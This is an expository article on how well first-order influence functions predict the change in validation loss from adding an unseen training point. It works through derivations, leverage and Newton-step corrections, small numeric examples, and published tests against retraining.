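# How well influence estimates predict the loss change from adding an unseen training point

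## The question and the first-order formula

Suppose someone has trained a machine-learning model and wants to know whether adding one more labelled example to the training set would make it better or worse. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model with that example and compare the results. This is usually practical for one example, but rarely for each of a hundred thousand candidates. Influence functions, a technique from the robust statistics of the 1970s, avoid the retraining. They use gradients and curvature at the current model to predict how its error on held-out data would change.

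The prediction is an approximation, and its quality varies greatly between kinds of model. Most published tests of influence functions remove a point from the training set and compare the prediction with the actual result. Adding a point is closely related to removing one, but a removal test does not check quite the same calculation.

### Training, validation loss and curvature

A model has a vector of adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network. A loss function $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a labelled example $z=(x,y)$, which pairs an input $x$ with its correct output $y$. Training on a set $D$ of $n$ examples means looking for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

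$$\hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so practitioners hold out a validation set and compute the average loss on it. This validation loss, $V(\theta)$, estimates the model's error on new data.

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At the minimum of the training loss the slopes are all zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. The Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move away from the minimum. A small move in a direction of high curvature raises the training loss a lot, while even a large move in a flat direction barely raises it. The inverse matrix $H^{-1}$ has large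 values along flat directions and small values along directions of high curvature.

The derivation follows *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) in assuming that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that training has reached its unique minimum. Then $H$ is positive definite and therefore invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't, which causes much of the trouble with influence estimates.

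### Adding a point and taking it away

A candidate point is a labelled example $z$ outside $D$ that might join it. Its add-one-in effect is the true change in validation loss when the model is retrained with the candidate included:

$$A(z;D)=V\big(\hat\theta(D\cup\{z\})\big)-V\big(\hat\theta(D)\big).$$

A negative value means that the loss falls, so the candidate helps. The leave-one-out effect is the true change when the model is retrained without one of its training points. For a point $z$ in a training set $D'$,

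$$L(z;D')=V\big(\hat\theta(D'\setminus\{z\})\big)-V\big(\hat\theta(D')\big).$$

Negative again means that the loss falls, which here marks a training point the model does better without.

Sign conventions for influence differ across papers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses positive influence for points that improve the model. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) also flips the sign, so that the best candidate gets the largest score. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check the convention first, because a correlation of $-0.8$ may be a good result under the opposite convention.

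Now take $D'=D\cup\{z\}$. The two definitions then involve the same pair of models in opposite order, and

$$A(z;D)=-L(z;D\cup\{z\}).$$

The effect of adding $z$ to $D$ is exactly the negative of the effect of removing $z$ from $D\cup\{z\}$. This identity does not require convexity, and it holds for any training procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.

The identity applies only to the true effects. An estimate of $A(z;D)$ starts from a model trained without $z$, while an estimate of $L(z;D\cup\{z\})$ starts from a model trained with it. Gradients and curvature differ between the two models, so the two estimates of the same quantity can differ.

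A candidate $z$ includes its label $y$, so the loss on $z$ and its gradient depend on $y$. The label is still unknown when one is deciding whether to pay for it, so the estimate needs a substitute. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes the usual substitutes, trying every possible label or training a second model to guess it, and calls them impractical for regression. Yao and colleagues average over labels predicted by an ensemble of models. Errors in the guessed label add to any error in the influence formula, so a test of the formula itself should use the true label.

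### Deriving the score

Retraining is a jump from one dataset to another. The derivation turns the jump into a continuous change by giving the candidate a weight $\epsilon$ and following the minimum as the weight grows from zero:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the current model. For every $\epsilon$ the slopes of the weighted objective vanish at its minimum, which gives the optimality condition

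$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters depend on $\epsilon$, so the chain rule brings in second derivatives:

$$\Big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))\Big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Set $\epsilon=0$. The bracket reduces to $H$. Writing $g_z=\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ for the candidate gradient at the current model,

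$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_z.$$

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) derive the first-order formula using the implicit function theorem, which guarantees under suitable conditions that the minimum moves smoothly with $\epsilon$. They derive it for a new training example, whereas most presentations start from one already in the training set. Koh and Liang derive it from a Taylor expansion of the optimality condition and describe their argument as not fully rigorous.

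One more use of the chain rule carries the parameter change over to the validation loss. With $g_V=\nabla V(\hat\theta)$ for the validation gradient, $dV/d\epsilon=-g_V^\top H^{-1}g_z$ at $\epsilon=0$. A full extra training point corresponds to $\epsilon=1/n$, so multiplying the derivative by $1/n$ gives the add-one-in score:

$$A(z;D)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{n}\,g_V^\top H^{-1}g_z.$$

The first-order formula combines three quantities: the candidate gradient, the validation gradient and the inverse Hessian. The candidate gradient is close to zero for an example the model already fits well, so such an example scores close to zero whatever its content. The validation gradient shows which parameter changes affect held-out error. The inverse Hessian converts the candidate gradient into an estimate of how the parameters would move, given the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as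 the "resistance" of the other training points. Yao and colleagues interpret it as a proxy for uncertainty, since it gives extra weight to directions that the current data barely constrain.

The formula can be checked by hand when the model is an arithmetic mean. With the loss $\ell(z,\theta)=\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the minimiser is the mean of the data and the Hessian is 1. Suppose the training set is 8, 9, 11 and 12, with mean 10, and the only validation point is 14, which gives a validation loss of 8. Adding a candidate point of 20 and retraining moves the mean to 12 and lowers the validation loss to 2, so the add-one-in effect is $-6$. The validation gradient is $10-14=-4$ and the candidate gradient is $10-20=-10$, so the score is $-\tfrac14\cdot(-4)\cdot(-10)=-10$, which has the right sign but is two thirds too large in magnitude.

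We can also start from the five-point model, whose mean is 12, and estimate the effect of removing 20. The gradients have shrunk to $-2$ and $-8$, because the mean has already moved towards both points. The removal estimate is $\tfrac15\cdot(-2)\cdot(-8)=3.2$, against a true leave-one-out effect of 6. For the same pair of models, the first-order formula therefore overestimates the effect of adding the point and underestimates the effect of removing it. The errors are this large because the dataset is so small. With 4,000 points averaging 10, both estimates are within 0.1% of the true effect.

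Grosse and colleagues call the adding and removing formulations equivalent because a first-order approximation is symmetric. This is correct for a single fitted model, where weights of $+1/n$ and $-1/n$ give predictions of equal size and opposite sign. But a new candidate is not in the training set, so it cannot be removed, and the leave-one-out experiments in the literature evaluate the formula at a model that has already trained on the point in question. Good agreement in such an experiment supports the add-one-in score to the extent that fitting one point barely changes the gradients and the curvature. That assumption is safe for an ordinary point in a large regression, but much less safe for an unusual point or for a network flexible enough to drive the loss on each training example close to zero.

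### The weight, the Hessian and the regulariser

The enlarged training set has $n+1$ points, so a weight of $1/n$ can look like a slip. Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, explain it by carrying the candidate in the training sum from the start with weight zero. Retraining on $D\cup\{z\}$ minimises the average over $n+1$ losses. Multiply that average by $(n+1)/n$, which leaves the location of the minimum unchanged, and it becomes

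$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta)=R(\theta)+\frac{1}{n}\ell(z,\theta).$$

So $\epsilon=1/n$ reproduces the retrained model exactly. The approximation enters only when a straight line replaces the path from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=1/n$.

The step is $1/(n+1)$ if the total weight is held at one, so that the old data loses weight as the candidate gains it. The derivative at zero is the same, so the estimate is multiplied by $n/(n+1)$. For the mean, this version gives the new parameter exactly ($10+\tfrac15\cdot10=12$), because every point in this model contributes the same curvature. The factor is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

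The Hessian $H$ excludes the candidate because the candidate's curvature is multiplied by $\epsilon$, and the derivative is taken at $\epsilon=0$. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing robot demonstrations, makes this exclusion part of its definition. Including the candidate's curvature with weight $1/n$ gives a different estimator, a full Newton step, which needs a slightly different inverse for each candidate. Code can easily include this curvature by mistake, because leave-one-out software computes the Hessian over a training set that contains the point under study. Merging the candidates into the training file before running that software adds their curvature to $H$.

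Many training objectives include a regularisation penalty, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, to keep the parameters small. The penalty's curvature, here $\lambda I$, therefore belongs in $H$. Whether the penalty also belongs in the candidate gradient depends on what the retraining run holds fixed.

- Suppose the coefficient $\lambda$ stands beside the average loss and keeps its value when the training set grows. Rescaling the objective as before leaves an extra $\tfrac{1}{n}\cdot\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, so the candidate brings its own share of the penalty and its gradient is $g_z+\lambda\hat\theta$.
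- Suppose instead that a fixed penalty stands beside the sum of the losses. Then the candidate adds its own loss and nothing else, and its gradient is $g_z$.

Koh and Liang fold any regulariser into the loss of each point, which matches the average-loss case. Their support vector machine, a linear classifier, has an objective of this form, with a fixed $0.005\|w\|^2$ added to an average loss. Using the wrong gradient shifts every score by the same amount, with magnitude $\tfrac{\lambda}{n}\,g_V^\top H^{-1}\hat\theta$. This doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, so a rank correlation can't reveal the mistake. But it can change the sign of a score, which matters to anyone who discards candidates by sign, as Yang and colleagues do.

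Damping adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the inverse exists and is stable. An unregularised linear model has no invertible Hessian once its parameters outnumber its training examples, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that modern models are commonly in this position. Damping looks like a regulariser in the formula, but training never used the damping term. A damped score therefore describes a problem with somewhat more curvature than the one the model was trained on. Heavy damping shrinks the predicted movement most in the flat directions, where the undamped formula predicts the largest changes.

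### Scoring a whole pool

The formula would be of little use if every candidate needed its own matrix inversion. Even one explicit inversion is out of the question for a large model: with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. The way round this is to group the product differently. Compute

$$s=H^{-1}g_V$$

once, and then score each candidate as $-\tfrac{1}{n}\,s^\top g_z$. The vector $s$ depends on the training set and the validation set and contains nothing about any candidate, so one inverse-Hessian-vector product serves the entire pool. After that, a candidate costs one gradient and one dot product. Grosse and colleagues count this order of operations among the main computational advantages over retraining.

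Finding $s$ means solving the linear system $Hs=g_V$, which can be done without writing $H$ down. Koh and Liang use conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute one training example's contribution to such a product in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. They also use a stochastic variant that samples a single training point at each step. On logistic regression with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave an accurate result. They checked this by removing training points, but $s$ is calculated the same way when the points to score are new.

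Because $V$ is an average over the validation set, its gradient is the average of the gradients for each validation example, so using more examples doesn't add linear systems to solve. Koh and Liang scored training points against one test example at a time, which requires computing a new $s$ for each test example. Yang and colleagues scored against all validation examples at once and say this makes large pools of synthetic data manageable.

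The remaining computation is the gradient for each candidate point, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. For a modest pool, this is roughly as much computation as one pass of training over the pool. For a corpus of pretraining text, it becomes a serious burden. Grosse and colleagues, working with language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treat it as a second bottleneck alongside the inverse, which they could only approximate.

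### Dropping the Hessian

The cheapest shortcut is to leave the Hessian out, which amounts to replacing it with the identity matrix:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,g_V^\top g_z.$$

This is the gradient dot product. It predicts the effect of a single gradient-descent step on the candidate, since moving to $\hat\theta-\eta g_z$ changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\,g_V^\top g_z$. Retraining instead continues until the model has also adjusted to the rest of the data.

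The adjustment can reverse the answer. Take a model with two parameters and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_V=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_z=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the gradients is 0.5, so the shortcut predicts that the validation loss falls by $0.5/n$, but the full score predicts a rise of about $0.83/n$. The candidate pushes the second parameter down, which by itself would lower the validation loss. But the training loss is steep when both parameters move in the same direction and flat when they move in opposite directions, so refitting raises the first parameter as the second falls. For this validation set, the rise in the first parameter increases the loss more than the fall in the second reduces it.

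Koh and Liang found a real case of the same failure in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. With labels coded as $\pm1$ and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the score of a candidate $(x,y)$ for a validation example $(x_v,y_v)$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,y_v\,y\;\sigma(-y_v\hat\theta^\top x_v)\;\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)\;x_v^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Without the inverse Hessian, the last factor becomes $x_v^\top x$. Pixel values are never negative, so this product is never negative either, and the sign of the estimated influence depends only on the labels. Every training image of a 7 then looks helpful for a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 looks harmful. Under the full formula, however, many training images with the same label as the test image are harmful. These images were already in the training set, but the argument about signs is algebraic and also applies to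 new candidates. The factor $\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)$ is large for examples the model gets wrong, and when Koh and Liang left it out, they overestimated the influence of many points that the model already fitted well.

The shortcut is still useful. If the curvature is similar in all directions, $H$ is close to a multiple of the identity and the two formulas rank candidates almost alike. The shortcut also avoids the difficulties of inverting a badly behaved matrix. It is the natural baseline for more elaborate scores, because a method that accounts for curvature ought to predict better than one that ignores it.

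### Where the formula comes from

Around 1970 the statistician John Tukey proposed the sensitivity curve, which is the change in an estimate when a made-up observation is added to the sample, multiplied by the new sample size. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, presents it as a variant of the jackknife, which omits observations, and recalls that it circulated in a mimeographed draft of Tukey's *Exploratory Data Analysis* but never reached the printed book. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, supplied the infinitesimal counterpart, the derivative of an estimator with respect to the data distribution. For the sample variance, *Asymptotic expected sensitivity function and its applications to nonparametric correlation estimators* (2024) shows that Tukey's finite quantity converges to Hampel's derivative, $(x-\mu)^2-\sigma^2$,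 as the sample grows. Work on regression then shifted attention to deletion, because analysts want to know which cases a fitted line depends on. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, for the parameter formula; an earlier experiment by Cook and Weisberg had 24 cases and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017, but still asked what would happen without a given training point. In 2020 Yang and colleagues returned to added points to filter synthetic examples the model had never trained on, and Agia and colleagues later defined "add-one-in influence" alongside the leave-one-out kind.

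## The error from extrapolating a tiny weight to a whole point

The add-one-in score takes the slope of the validation loss at weight zero and extends it in a straight line to weight $1/n$. If the model has a single optimum, training has reached it, and the inverse Hessian is accurate, the only remaining error comes from this extrapolation. Part of the error arises because the candidate adds curvature to the training loss as its weight grows, so each further increase moves the parameters less. The rest arises because the validation loss is also curved, so its slope changes as the parameters move.

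### The exact update in linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for the first part. Let the loss be half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y-x^\top\theta)^2$, and let $X$ be the matrix with one row of inputs per training example, so that $nH=X^\top X$. A candidate $(x,y)$ has the residual $r=y-x^\top\hat\theta$, the amount by which the current model misses its label. Its gradient is $-r\,x$, and the first-order formula predicts the parameter shift

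$$\Delta_{\text{pred}}=(X^\top X)^{-1}x\,r.$$

Retraining adds $xx^\top$ to $X^\top X$, and the true shift solves $(X^\top X+xx^\top)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}=x\,r$. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix $A$ after such an addition:

$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

Put $A=X^\top X$ and multiply by $x\,r$. Everything collapses to

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{pred}}}{1+h},\qquad h=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

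The candidate's leverage, $h$, measures how far its inputs lie from the directions that the training data already cover, and does not depend on its label. An input similar to thousands of existing ones has leverage near zero, while a combination of features that the training set barely contains can have very large leverage. The prediction overshoots because it uses the initial residual throughout, whereas the actual residual shrinks to $r/(1+h)$ as the parameters adjust to fit the candidate.

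We can also start from the model that has trained on the candidate and estimate the effect of removing it. In that model, the residual is already down to $r/(1+h)$, and the inverse matrix is smaller by another factor of $1+h$ in the candidate's direction. The removal estimate is therefore $\Delta_{\text{pred}}/(1+h)^2$ in size, which is too small by the same factor by which the addition estimate was too large. The true shift is the geometric mean of the two estimates. In the earlier example of the arithmetic mean, the candidate 20 has a leverage of $\tfrac14$, so the addition estimate is 2.5, the removal estimate is 1.6, and the true shift is 2.

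*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) restates a long-known result in statistics: the exact effect of deleting one observation is the first-order estimate divided by $1-h'$, where $h'$ is the leverage of a point inside the training set. This is the same correction as for adding a point, since $h'=h/(1+h)$. *TICDA* (2026), a method for tracing predictions on tabular data back to individual examples, covers both cases for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). Removing an amount $t$ of a point's weight multiplies the first-order shift by $t/(1-th')$. Setting $t=1$ deletes the point, and setting $t=-1$ adds a second copy.

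A training point's leverage $h'$ stays below 1 because the model has already been fitted to that point. The leverages of all training points add up to the number of parameters $d$, so at most $2d$ of them can reach one half. A candidate's leverage $h$ has no upper limit, and neither does the sum of leverages over the pool, so every candidate can have a leverage above 1 if the pool comes from a region the training data don't cover.

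Adding higher-order terms does not always improve the score. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that successive Taylor approximations of a removal are truncations of a series. For one point, the series is $1+h'+h'^2+\dots$, which always converges because $h'$ is below 1. The corresponding series for an addition is $1-h+h^2-\dots$, which converges only when $h$ is below 1. When $h$ is above 1, extra terms make the estimate worse.

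### Four candidates in a one-parameter model

Suppose the model is $y=\theta x$ with current slope $\theta=1$, and the squared training inputs sum to 10. The validation set is the single point $(1,2)$. The model predicts 1 there, so the validation loss is 0.5 and its gradient is $-1$. A candidate with input $x$ has leverage $x^2/10$.

| Candidate | Residual | Leverage | Predicted shift | True shift | Predicted loss change | True loss change |
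|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 3) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.182 | −0.20 | −0.165 |
| B (5, 7) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.286 | −1.00 | −0.245 |
| C (2, 6) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.571 | −0.80 | −0.408 |
| D (1, 0) | −1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.091 | +0.10 | +0.095 |

The score ranks B first and C second, but C is the better candidate by a wide margin. It ranks A and D correctly. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings is 0.8, where 1 means complete agreement. The score is much less accurate about the sizes of the changes than about their order. The predicted falls of 1.00 and 0.80 are impossible because the validation loss is 0.5 and can't go below zero.

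The model's error on B is no larger than its error on A. B's score is five times as large because its input is five times as large, but the large input also gives B high leverage, which limits how far the parameter moves. A second-order Taylor estimate would not fix the prediction, because it multiplies the predicted shift by $1-h$, which gives $-1.5$ and has the wrong sign.

More extreme inputs widen the gap between the addition and removal estimates. The candidate $(10,0)$ has a leverage of 10. The score for adding it predicts a shift of $-10$, but the true shift is $-0.91$. Removing it again moves the slope back by 0.91, but the removal estimate is 0.083. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) proves that, in general, as the inputs of a training point grow by a factor $\lambda$, its removal score goes to zero at the rate $1/\lambda^2$. By the exact update, the true effect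 approaches a constant in the same limit, while the score for adding the point grows like $\lambda^2$. Such a point would therefore have a negligible removal score but one of the most extreme addition scores in the pool.

### Logistic regression and the Newton step

Most models with a single optimum have no exact update of this kind. In logistic regression the curvature depends on the parameters, so the Hessian changes during retraining for the old points as well as the new one. A good approximation is a single Newton step, which fits a quadratic to the new training objective at the current parameters and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. Writing $C_z$ for the Hessian of the candidate's own loss, the step is

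$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=-\frac1n\Big(H+\frac1n C_z\Big)^{-1}g_z.$$

The only difference from the first-order formula is the term $C_z/n$. For squared error the objective is already quadratic, so the step is exact. For logistic regression, let $p$ be the probability that the current model gives to the label 1. Then $C_z=p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, and the Sherman–Morrison identity again turns the matrix inverse into a division:

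$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{pred}}}{1+\tilde h},\qquad \tilde h=p(1-p)\,x^\top(nH)^{-1}x.$$

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses this generalised leverage to correct estimates for removed points, dividing by $1-\tilde h$. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applies the version for added points to language model rankings.

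In linear and binary logistic regression, the correction changes the length of the parameter shift but not its direction, because one example contributes curvature in only one direction. In a classifier with several classes, each example contributes curvature in several directions, so the correction can turn the shift as well as shrink it. Removing two different points at once has the same effect. To show this, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built a set of 120 points in 60 dimensions and found pairs of points for which the first-order estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs.

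The Newton step's advantage over the first-order estimate depends on the number of parameters. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with $d$ Gaussian features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When one random point is removed, the Newton step misses the retrained parameters by about $d/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the first-order estimate misses them by about $d^{3/2}/n^2$. Removing a point moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt d/n$, so the relative errors are about $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step and $d/n$ for the first-order estimate. The latter is the average leverage, as the linear formula would suggest. For a candidate from the same distribution, the leading term of the first-order error has the same size and the opposite sign, so these rates should carry over to additions.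 They may not hold for a candidate from another distribution.

The Newton step can also mispredict the effect of a mislabelled candidate, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in the candidate's curvature is close to zero whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose the total existing training loss behaves like $5(\theta-1)^2$, and add a candidate with the input 20 and the label 0. At $\theta=1$, the model gives the label 1 a probability of almost exactly 1, so the candidate has a gradient of about 20 and almost no curvature. The first-order formula and the Newton step both predict a shift of about $-2$. The true shift is $-1$, because at $\theta=0$ the model is unsure about the candidate, whose gradient has halved to 10 and is balanced by the gradient of the existing loss. The candidate's curvature becomes large only as $\theta$ approaches 0, so a calculation at $\theta=1$ misses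 it.

### The curvature of the validation loss

Even an exact parameter shift $\Delta$ leaves the second part of the error. The change in validation loss is

$$V(\hat\theta+\Delta)-V(\hat\theta)\approx g_V^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_V\,\Delta,$$

where $H_V$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The score keeps the first term and drops the second. For candidate C, correcting for leverage brings the predicted change from $-0.80$ to $-0.571$, and the second-order term adds 0.163 to reach the true $-0.408$.

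If the validation loss is convex, the neglected term is never negative. In linear regression, when the score predicts that a candidate will lower the loss, both parts of the error therefore exaggerate the benefit, so the true improvement is never larger than predicted. When the score predicts a rise, the two parts have opposite signs, as they do for candidate D. The loss still rises, because the true shift has the same direction as the predicted one and a convex function lies above its tangent. A positive score therefore always has the correct sign, although a negative score may not. Discarding every candidate with a positive score removes none that would lower the loss, but some of the remaining candidates may raise it.

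Negative scores are most likely to mislead when the validation gradient is near zero, meaning the current model is already close to the best parameters for the validation set. Almost any movement then raises the loss. If the validation point in the example is changed to $(1,1.1)$, the best slope is 1.1 and the gradient is only $-0.1$. Candidate C now has a score of $-0.08$, but retraining moves the slope to 1.57, far past the best value, and the loss rises by 0.106. Candidate B also changes from helpful to harmful. The Spearman correlation over the four candidates drops to 0, although the training data and the candidates have not changed.

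This error can remain large relative to the score even in a large dataset. For a fixed validation gradient, the first-order term shrinks like $1/n$ and the second-order term like $1/n^2$, but the validation gradient usually shrinks too, because a model with more training data sits closer to the validation optimum. In the arithmetic mean example, suppose the training, validation and candidate points all come from one population of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected validation loss above its minimum is $\sigma^2/2n$, so one more point lowers it on average by $\sigma^2/\big(2n(n+1)\big)$. The average score is $-\sigma^2/n^2$, which overstates the average benefit by a factor of about two, however large $n$ becomes. The ranking hardly suffers, because with a large validation set the scores of individual candidates vary by about $\sqrt n$ times their average, but the average score of a pool is a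 poor forecast of how much one more random point will lower the loss.

A direct remedy is to estimate the new parameters first and then compute the actual validation loss at those parameters. Koh and colleagues found that this reduces the error on test loss but takes more computation. The added computation is considerable for a pool of candidates, because each one needs its own parameter shift and its own pass over the validation set, and a single linear solve is no longer enough for the whole pool. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two methods in their removal tests and found no major difference.

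*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that influence estimates became ineffective once a neural network had converged on data with noisy labels, whether or not the estimate of the parameter change used the Hessian. The paper attributes this mainly to a sharply curved validation loss, which makes it hard to predict the loss change from the parameter change. It also proves a bound on how often an estimate gets the sign wrong, which tightens as the highest validation loss in a small neighbourhood of the parameters falls.

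Their proposal has two steps. They tune the network on the validation set with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance. At such a flat minimum the validation gradient has almost vanished, so they drop the first-order term and keep the second. With $\tilde g_z$ for the example's gradient and $\tilde H_V$ for the validation Hessian at the tuned parameters, the score is

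$$\tilde g_z^\top\,\tilde H_V^{-1}\,\tilde g_z.$$

They tested the new score on photographs from CIFAR-10N, where human annotators had supplied many wrong labels. The task was to separate mislabelled from correctly labelled images, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing. On the noisiest labels the new score reached 96.5%, against 65.7% for a standard influence estimate and 79.0% for the same estimate at its best training checkpoint. To find the source of the gain, they also swapped the components one at a time. At the flat minimum, the standard parameter change with the standard loss change gave 41.5%, and replacing only the loss change raised this to 95.9%.

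These numbers support the point about vanishing validation gradients, but they are weak evidence about the add-one-in effect. The new score is always positive, so its sign can't distinguish a helpful candidate from a harmful one. It measures how strongly an example conflicts with a model tuned on clean data, which is a sensible way to find wrong labels. Ye and colleagues judged the score by detection, relabelling and similar tasks, and did not compare it with the loss of retrained models. Their derivation adds an example with a small weight to the validation objective, not to the training set.

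### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the formula by removing training images, using the logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits described earlier. For a test image that the model got wrong, they selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. One would expect this from the theory, because a single image has little leverage when there are so many training images and a regularisation penalty.

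Koh and Liang repeated the test with a support vector machine, whose hinge loss falls in a straight line and then stays at zero once an example is safely on the right side of the boundary. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it carries no information about how close an example is to it. Influence estimates considerably overstated the effect of removing the 100 most influential points. When Koh and Liang computed the estimates with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the Pearson correlation, which compares values rather than ranks, was 0.95. Adding a new point should cause the same problem, because its pull on the boundary stops abruptly once it clears the kink, but the straight-line estimate extrapolates as if the pull continued. The rule that removals are underestimated and additions overestimated therefore holds only for a loss whose second derivative describes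 the curvature properly. Koh and Liang also tried a small convolutional network that had not converged, and the correlation was still 0.86, though networks depart from the formula for reasons that go beyond extrapolation.

Koh and colleagues tried to make the approximation fail. They trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets of hospital readmissions, spam, two kinds of images, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. They removed about 1,700 groups of points from each dataset, one group at a time, and retrained the model after each removal. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training set. Some were random, while others shared a feature value, formed a cluster, or consisted of points with large estimated influence in the same direction, so that their effects would add up.

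The sizes of the estimates were often far off, but their order was close to that of the actual effects, with Spearman correlations between 0.8 and 1.0. The estimates were mostly too small, though this pattern did not hold for test loss when removing a group lowered it. This fits the asymmetry described above, since the curvature of the test loss makes falls smaller and rises larger. The Newton step closely matched the actual effects in most settings, which suggests that the error came mainly from ignoring the curvature of the removed points. Stronger regularisation also improved the correlation, as expected, because a penalty adds curvature that does not depend on which points are present.

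Koh and colleagues note that the underestimate for removals becomes an overestimate for additions. Reversing the sign in their formula for removing several copies of one point shows that the true shift from adding $m$ copies of a candidate is the predicted shift divided by $1+m\tilde h$, so the error can be large even when the leverage $\tilde h$ is small. Ten copies of candidate A have a predicted shift of 2 and a true shift of 1, although the prediction for a single copy is only 10% off. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) uses the first-order formula to predict the effect of adding subsets of points in binary classification. Such estimates will be too large whenever the points in a subset resemble each other.

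### When the order survives

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the estimates ranked the effects so well when they got the sizes so wrong, and they constructed artificial data on which the ranking was not so good. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain much of this in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Their method multiplies each training point's first-order removal estimate by $1/(1-\tilde h)$ and adds up the results for a group. They tested it on five binary classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, either at random or in structured groups. The uncorrected estimates typically underestimated the effects measured by retraining, while the rescaled ones were close. On film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features, but only the rescaled one stayed accurate as the researchers cut the dataset down. On 1,800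 images of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features each, the uncorrected estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation.

If most points have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every estimate by nearly the same number, so the uncorrected estimates have the wrong size but still rank the points correctly. When leverages differ, the ranking can be wrong too, as it was in the cats-versus-dogs task. The relation between estimated and actual effect there depended on how the groups were chosen, and even the ranking of groups was unreliable. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression, where for some choices of labels the uncorrected estimate fails to identify the most influential training point. They warn that estimates can have a high overall correlation with actual effects and still be badly wrong on the extreme points, which are usually the ones people are looking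 for.

The same reasoning works for additions, with $1+h$ in place of $1/(1-h')$. Leaving validation curvature aside, the score puts candidate $i$ ahead of candidate $j$ when it should be behind if the ratio of their predicted benefits is smaller than the ratio of their correction factors:

$$1<\frac{\text{benefit}_i}{\text{benefit}_j}<\frac{1+h_i}{1+h_j}.$$

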